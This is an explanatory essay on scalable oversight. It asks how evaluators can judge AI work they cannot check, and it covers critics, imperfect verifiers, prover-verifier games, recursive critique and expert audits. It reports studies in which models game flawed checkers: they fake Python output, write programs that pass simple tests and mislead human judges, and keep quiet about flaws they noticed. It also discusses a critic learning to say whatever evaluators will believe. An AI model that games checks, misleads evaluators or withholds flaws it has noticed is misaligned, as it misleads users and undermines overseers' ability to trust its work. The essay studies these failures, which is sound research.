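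Computers made the question practical for mathematicians. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to work through a very large number of cases, and they write that nobody can check it without one.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Traditionally, a person could read a proof from beginning to end and see that it was right. Accepting this one meant trusting that a computer had run correctly, which is closer to trusting an experiment.

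Tymoczko's argument is about how we know that a theorem is true. A year earlier, Mark Steiner had raised the separate issue that even a proof that leaves no doubt may fail to explain its result. *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (Weber and Verhoeven, 2002) describes Steiner's view that an explanatory proof refers to a property that distinguishes something in the theorem from other members of its family, and makes it clear that the result depends on that property.

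The earlier claim that n³ − n is always divisible by 6 shows the difference. The remainder when you divide n³ − n by 6 depends only on the remainder when you divide n by 6, so checking n from 0 to 5 is enough. The results are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. This proof is complete, but it doesn't explain why all six results are multiples of 6, so the pattern looks like a coincidence.

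The earlier argument, that n³ − n is the product of three consecutive numbers, shows what the result depends on and how changing that would affect the result. For example, four consecutive numbers include a multiple of 4, another even number and a multiple of 3, so their product is always divisible by 24. Checking cases could confirm this, but it would not have given the evaluator a reason to try 24.

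D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, argues that explanations in mathematics don't have to come from proofs, and calls the assumption that they do "proof chauvinism". If that is right, an evaluator who wants to understand a result need not wait for a better proof. A picture such as Speyer's tangent lines might help them more.

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston attributed his colleagues' unease about the four-color proof mainly to their wish to understand why the theorem was true, rather than to doubts about it. Early in his own career, he proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He came to believe that he had given people answers without passing on the way of thinking that had produced them, and he later put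 more effort into teaching others how he thought.

### Believing what one cannot assess

Much of what people know rests on evidence they could not evaluate themselves. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives his own belief in relativity as an example. He cannot read the books and articles that support it and suspects that he lacks the mathematical ability to learn how. He argues that his belief is still rational because he has good reasons to think that physicists have good reasons for believing it.

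Hardwig considers the objection that a responsible person should look into the evidence and decide for themselves. Someone who tried to do this for everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because nobody has time to become an expert in every subject. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Otherwise, many of the beliefs in any complex society would count as irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

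For Hardwig, trust cannot fully replace evidence. A layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says, and someone at the end of the chain of trust must have examined that evidence. He also admits that a layperson can usually spot only the most obvious frauds. A layperson can ask other experts who is reliable, but then depends on those experts too.

An evaluator who confirms a witness is in a stronger position than Hardwig's layperson, because they have seen for themselves that the work is wrong. Fixing the work requires more understanding, but the evaluator can rely on a programmer or a model that they have good reason to think understands the flaw, as long as they can check the result in some way beyond rerunning the original witness.

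A failed test is enough to reject a program, but deciding whether to trust the author model's next program is harder. Suppose two programs fail the same test. In the first, the author model wrote "less than" where it should have written "less than or equal to". The second contains a stored list of answers to the tests the author model expected, and returns nonsense for anything else. The first mistake is a reason to test boundary cases more carefully next time, but the stored answers are a reason to doubt every test the author model has passed so far.

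## What is lost when a flaw can be explained but not demonstrated?

A critic can explain why a shop's software should not repeat one pricing rule in forty places, but no input makes the software fail today. To reject the software, the evaluator must either understand the explanation well enough to see that it is right or trust the critic.

Suppose another shop's software keeps the rule in one place, which is sound design. A critic could object that a price change meant for one product will also change the price of every other product that uses the rule. Both critiques describe the code accurately and predict trouble that has not happened yet. A trial change would seem to support both, since the first program would need forty edits and a single edit to the second would change many prices. Only someone who understands how the shops set prices can tell which critique is misleading.

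In their experiment on summaries, Saunders and colleagues could ask the people who had planted flaws which critiques were valid, but this method works only when someone has planted the flaw.

A critique that nobody can confirm may still be useful evidence. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 pieces of work are flawed, and a critic makes a plausible objection to 60% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. It objects to 180 flawed pieces and 140 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a flaw from 30% to 56%. If the critic objected equally often to both, an objection would not change the chance of a flaw. But to measure those two rates, someone has to know which pieces were flawed.

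### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

People can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog without being able to say how. If AI systems detect some flaws in this way, a critic may be unable even to explain them. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then picked one of them in two different ways:

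- **By discrimination:** the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate.
- **By critique:** the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

The *discriminator-critique gap* is the difference in quality between answers chosen by discrimination and those chosen using critiques. Suppose half of all answers are good. Two answers to the same question will then both be good a quarter of the time, both be bad a quarter of the time, and differ half the time. If discrimination picks the good answer in 80% of the pairs that differ, 65% of all the answers it picks will be good. If using critiques picks the good answer in 70% of those pairs, 60% will be good, giving a gap of 5 points. A positive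 gap suggests that the model can detect flaws it does not explain. The same model did both tasks, so a difference in knowledge between discriminator and critic cannot cause the gap.

The gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. It showed no clear trend with model size. It stayed about the same across five models for summaries, may have shrunk for most of the other tasks, and seemed to grow for reading comprehension.

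The negative gaps may come from how the researchers measured them. When the model criticized a sum, a program that had the correct answer checked the critique. The model could therefore guess that a certain digit was wrong and have the program check the guess, while the discriminator had no such help. The positive gap for summaries is also hard to interpret. A discriminator might correctly label an answer as flawed because its writing style often goes with careless work, without detecting any particular flaw.

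Later work has found models leaving flaws unmentioned, though it does not repeat this comparison. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a knitting problem that gave two conflicting amounts of yarn. The model DeepSeek-R1 identified the conflict in its private reasoning but did not mention it in its answer to the user. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning, the models sometimes still reached the right answer without acknowledging the mistake. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with these silent corrections, and by adjusting it they could control how well the models detected errors.

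A model may fail to mention a flaw that it is able to explain. DeepSeek-R1 had already described the conflict, so a user could probably have learned about it by asking. The silent corrections are closer to what Saunders and colleagues were looking for.

### Information that no available test can confirm

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, has argued that training critics to explain everything they detect may not close the gap when nobody can check the explanations.

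Suppose a model is trained to predict what Alice will say next. The trainers can compare each prediction with what she says. To predict well, the model may have to work out what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts in the same way. Christiano calls information *inaccessible* if people cannot check it directly and a model does not provide it as a by-product of learning things they can check. Similarly, people can check what a computer's screen shows but may be unable to check whether someone has secretly taken control of it.

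Suppose the trainers now ask what Alice is thinking and reward answers that are plausible and consistent. A model might learn to report what it has inferred about her thoughts, or it might learn to predict which answer the trainers will reward most. The second kind of model would do at least as well on every test, because it would tell the truth whenever the trainers could check. It might also be easier to learn, since it needs only the prediction skill the model already has. The trainers could therefore end up with either kind and not know which.

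Likewise, a critic rewarded when evaluators find its explanations convincing may learn to report the flaws it detects, or to write whatever evaluators tend to believe. Christiano's argument is informal, and he thinks there may be ways around it, such as examining what happens inside the model.

### What training rewards if only demonstrated flaws count

Undemonstrated flaws also affect what author models learn. In this invented example, two author models are each wrong 30% of the time, and the trainers penalize only errors that a critic demonstrates. The critic can demonstrate all of the first model's errors and none of the second's, so only the first model is penalized.

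| Out of 100 pieces of work | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong, and the critic can demonstrate it | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the critic cannot demonstrate it | 0 | 30 |
| Score | 70% | 100% |

Training favours the second model, although it is wrong just as often. A model that is wrong with probability e, and whose errors the critic demonstrates with probability d, scores 1 − ed. The second model has d = 0, so it would still score 100% if it were wrong 60% of the time. Training would also favour it if detection were imperfect. If both models were wrong 30% of the time, and the critic demonstrated 80% of the first model's errors and 10% of the second's, they would score 76% and 97%.

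The argument assumes that the trainers treat work as sound unless someone demonstrates a flaw, that the critic does not improve, and that a model can learn to make one kind of error instead of another. It also does not show that training rewards hidden errors more than sound work, since a model that was never wrong would also score 100%. Training pushes the author model away from errors that the critic can demonstrate, but whether the model moves toward sound work or hidden errors depends on which is easier to learn.

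*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) mathematically analyses checker errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on the results of automatic checks. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward depends only on p, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 80% to 90% and q from 25% to 40%, the reward rises while the share of answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 60% to 54%.

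Two effects determine whether q grows. First, accepted errors earn rewards, so the more of them a model already makes, the more strongly training reinforces them. Second, as the model learns to give correct answers instead of rejected ones, accepted errors can become more or less common relative to correct answers. If they become less common by enough to outweigh the first effect, q falls.

Moya and colleagues also prove that trainers cannot discover the problem by studying the training record, however complete it is. The record contains the questions, the answers, the checker's verdicts and the state of the model. All of these would be the same if every accepted answer were correct, because training never uses information about whether an accepted answer is correct. The proof assumes that the checker stays the same and that the trainers have no other information about which answers are correct.

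### Experiments with imperfect checkers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They gave a perfect checker particular weaknesses. In one experiment, the checker also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about the 50th training step, nearly all of the model's wrong answers were close enough to be accepted. The model had become more accurate, but its accuracy levelled off below what it reached with a perfect checker, because almost every answer now earned the reward.

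Another checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like a Python program and make up the program's output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the checker made mistakes at random, the model learned more slowly but still reached about the same accuracy as with a checker that made no mistakes, because it could not learn to trigger the random ones.

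These were small models doing arithmetic, with weaknesses that the researchers had planted. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how people judged a model's programs before and after it was trained on a more natural reward. They had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The training raised the share of programs they accepted by 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed the share that were correct. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs written before the training and 47.9% of those written after it.

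The wrong programs often passed all the tests the students wrote, and were harder to read. Other tests would have exposed the errors, so someone could have demonstrated these flaws. When the researchers rewarded correctness on the full set of tests instead, the model's wrong answers misled people much less often.

The size of the effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the experiment encouraged misleading answers. In a second task, which asked questions about stories, the model usually saw too little of the story to answer. Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of this task with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. In the programming task, the original setup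 truncated about a third of the problem statements and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with people.

### Requiring work that people can check

Trainers can reward an author model for making its work easy to check as well as correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model rewarded only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems became more accurate. But its written solutions eventually became almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging them.

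They then trained two models against each other in a *prover-verifier game*. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, plays two roles. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats. As the verifier gets harder to fool, the prover has to write helpful solutions in which a mistake would be visible.

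People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, which is encouraging because the prover had trained only against a small model. But the prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively. The game also worked only with some sizes of verifier. A verifier built with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

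Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver works out the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary game. That last figure may be low partly because the model could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The training also requires only that the translator keep the solver's final answer, so a clear translation may not show how the solver reached it.

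Both methods need problems with known answers, because the trainers must know which solutions are wrong. Nobody has an answer key for questions such as whether a program will be easy to maintain. The methods might still help if a model that learns to write clearly about mathematics also writes clearly about other subjects, but neither experiment tested that.

### Trusting a critic because of its record

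An evaluator might trust a critic's unconfirmed explanations because the critic has usually been right when someone could check. This is reasonable only if the critic is about as reliable on flaws that nobody can check, and there is little direct evidence about whether it is.

Some skills carry over between checkable tasks. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that a model trained partly to criticize code scored 6.1 points higher on logic puzzles than the original model, and 4.0 points higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the puzzles tested the model's problem solving, not the accuracy of its critiques. *CritICL* (2026) describes giving models critiques of earlier mistakes to help them solve new problems. On mathematics problems, the models scored 59.7 with critiques of mathematics mistakes and 58.4 with critiques of science mistakes. Warnings about skipped steps or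 missing conditions seem to apply to both subjects, while a warning about the wrong formula often does not.

A critic's record can also mislead people about what the critic has learned. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) notes that if trainers reward a critic whenever its advice leads to a correct answer, the critic may learn to solve the problem itself and give the solution as its advice. It would have an excellent record but might be of little use on other kinds of task.

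For work with no correct answer, researchers often have to use another model as the judge. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) does this for critics of creative writing and research reports. Such a critic earns a high score when the judge rates the resulting work highly, but the judge and the critic may miss the same flaws.

A good record can also go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, cites a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If half of all answers were wrong and the verifier accepted every correct one, the share of accepted answers that were wrong would rise from about 24% to about 45%. The same verifier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An evaluator who relied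 on its overall record would trust it too much on the hardest problems, where they most needed help.

A fairer test would use reported flaws that nobody could confirm at the time but that later events confirmed or refuted. For example, a software company could save its critic's warnings about hard-to-maintain code and compare them two years later with the cost of repairs. Such a record takes years to build, and the company may have replaced the critic by then.

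### Judging the critique instead of the work

An evaluator who cannot judge a piece of work may still be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, using 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. Some people answered the questions. Others saw two people's answers and reasoning, criticized them and gave their own answers. A third group also saw two of these critiques, criticized the critiques and gave their own answers.

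On mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83% for those criticizing answers and 91% for those criticizing critiques. People at the later stages benefited from more work by others, so the researchers also compared groups that had put in about the same total effort. People criticizing critiques still did best at 91%, compared with 87% for a majority vote among people criticizing answers and 82% for a majority vote among people answering alone. On a difficult English exam, people criticizing critiques had almost no advantage, at 60.9% compared with 60.8% for a vote among people criticizing answers.

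Wen, Lou and colleagues then had people judge the work of an AI model, Qwen2.5-72B, on harder questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that people and the model answered correctly at each stage. In the last three rows, people were judging the model's work.

| Task | People: mathematics | Model: mathematics | People: English | Model: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 43.8 | 63.3 | 34.4 | 65.6 |
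| Criticize two answers | 68.8 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 65.6 |
| Criticize two critiques | 70.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 68.0 |
| Criticize two critiques of critiques | 65.6 | not tested | 71.9 | not tested |

Seeing the model's answers helped people a great deal, and they often did slightly better than the model. Adding further critiques did not steadily improve their scores, and the differences amount to only a few questions. A higher score also does not show that people understood the critiques, since they could have improved by copying a model that knew more than they did.

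Smaller AI models were poor at judging critiques. When only one of two critiques had reached the right answer, two models judging them were right 47% and 56% of the time. When both were wrong, the models were right less than 5% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the second result suggests a lasting problem. If every critique misses the same flaw, someone who looks only at the critiques will probably miss it too.

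### Paying for expert time

Experts with enough time to understand the work can sometimes judge a flaw that nobody can demonstrate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues regard such expert judgment as the best measure of correctness, but too expensive for large-scale training. The clinicians who looked for errors in medical answers took a median of 29 minutes per question, so 1,000 answers would take about 480 hours at that rate.

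Experts can instead audit a random sample. In the invented example, the second author model scored 100% because nobody penalized its errors. Suppose experts examine a tenth of its work and always find the errors. Each piece of work earns 1 point and loses F points if the experts find an error. The model's average is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 × F, which falls to the first model's 0.7 when F is 10. If the experts found only half the errors in the work they audited, F would have to be 20. With a penalty of 20, if the experts also wrongly condemned 5% of the sound work they audited, each piece of sound work would lose an average of 0.1 points.

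Moya and colleagues show how training can be corrected with audits, in which the trainers learn the truth about some of the answers that the checker accepted. The trainers use the results to push the model away from accepted errors and toward correct answers. This push must outweigh the reward the checker gives errors. In a test with a language model, correctness had been falling as the reward rose, and the correction reversed the decline. Their theory assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. The experts who judged faulty arguments in *FindTheFlaws* often failed to identify the error, so real audits would probably work less well.

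### Declining to use the work

Evaluators can also refuse work they cannot judge. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up any benefit from designs they don't understand. If they always reject such work, competitors who accept it may overtake them.

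Whether to accept the work depends on the stakes as well as on whether the critic is right. In the first invented example, the chance of a flaw was 56% when the critic objected and about 18% (120 of 680 pieces) when it did not. Suppose the evaluator gains G from sound work and loses L from flawed work. They should refuse the work if L is more than about 0.8 times G after an objection, or more than about 4.7 times G without one. An evaluator could therefore reasonably refuse a risky design because of a critique they cannot confirm, yet accept a cheap, easily replaced program despite a similar critique.

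Refusing work can also be a mistake, because 140 of the 320 pieces the critic objected to were sound. An evaluator who acts on every unconfirmed objection also lets the critic block any work. Evaluators can reduce both problems by using doubtful work where they can undo any damage it causes. The shop could run its software for now, keep a copy of the old system, and check all forty copies of the pricing rule whenever the rule changes.
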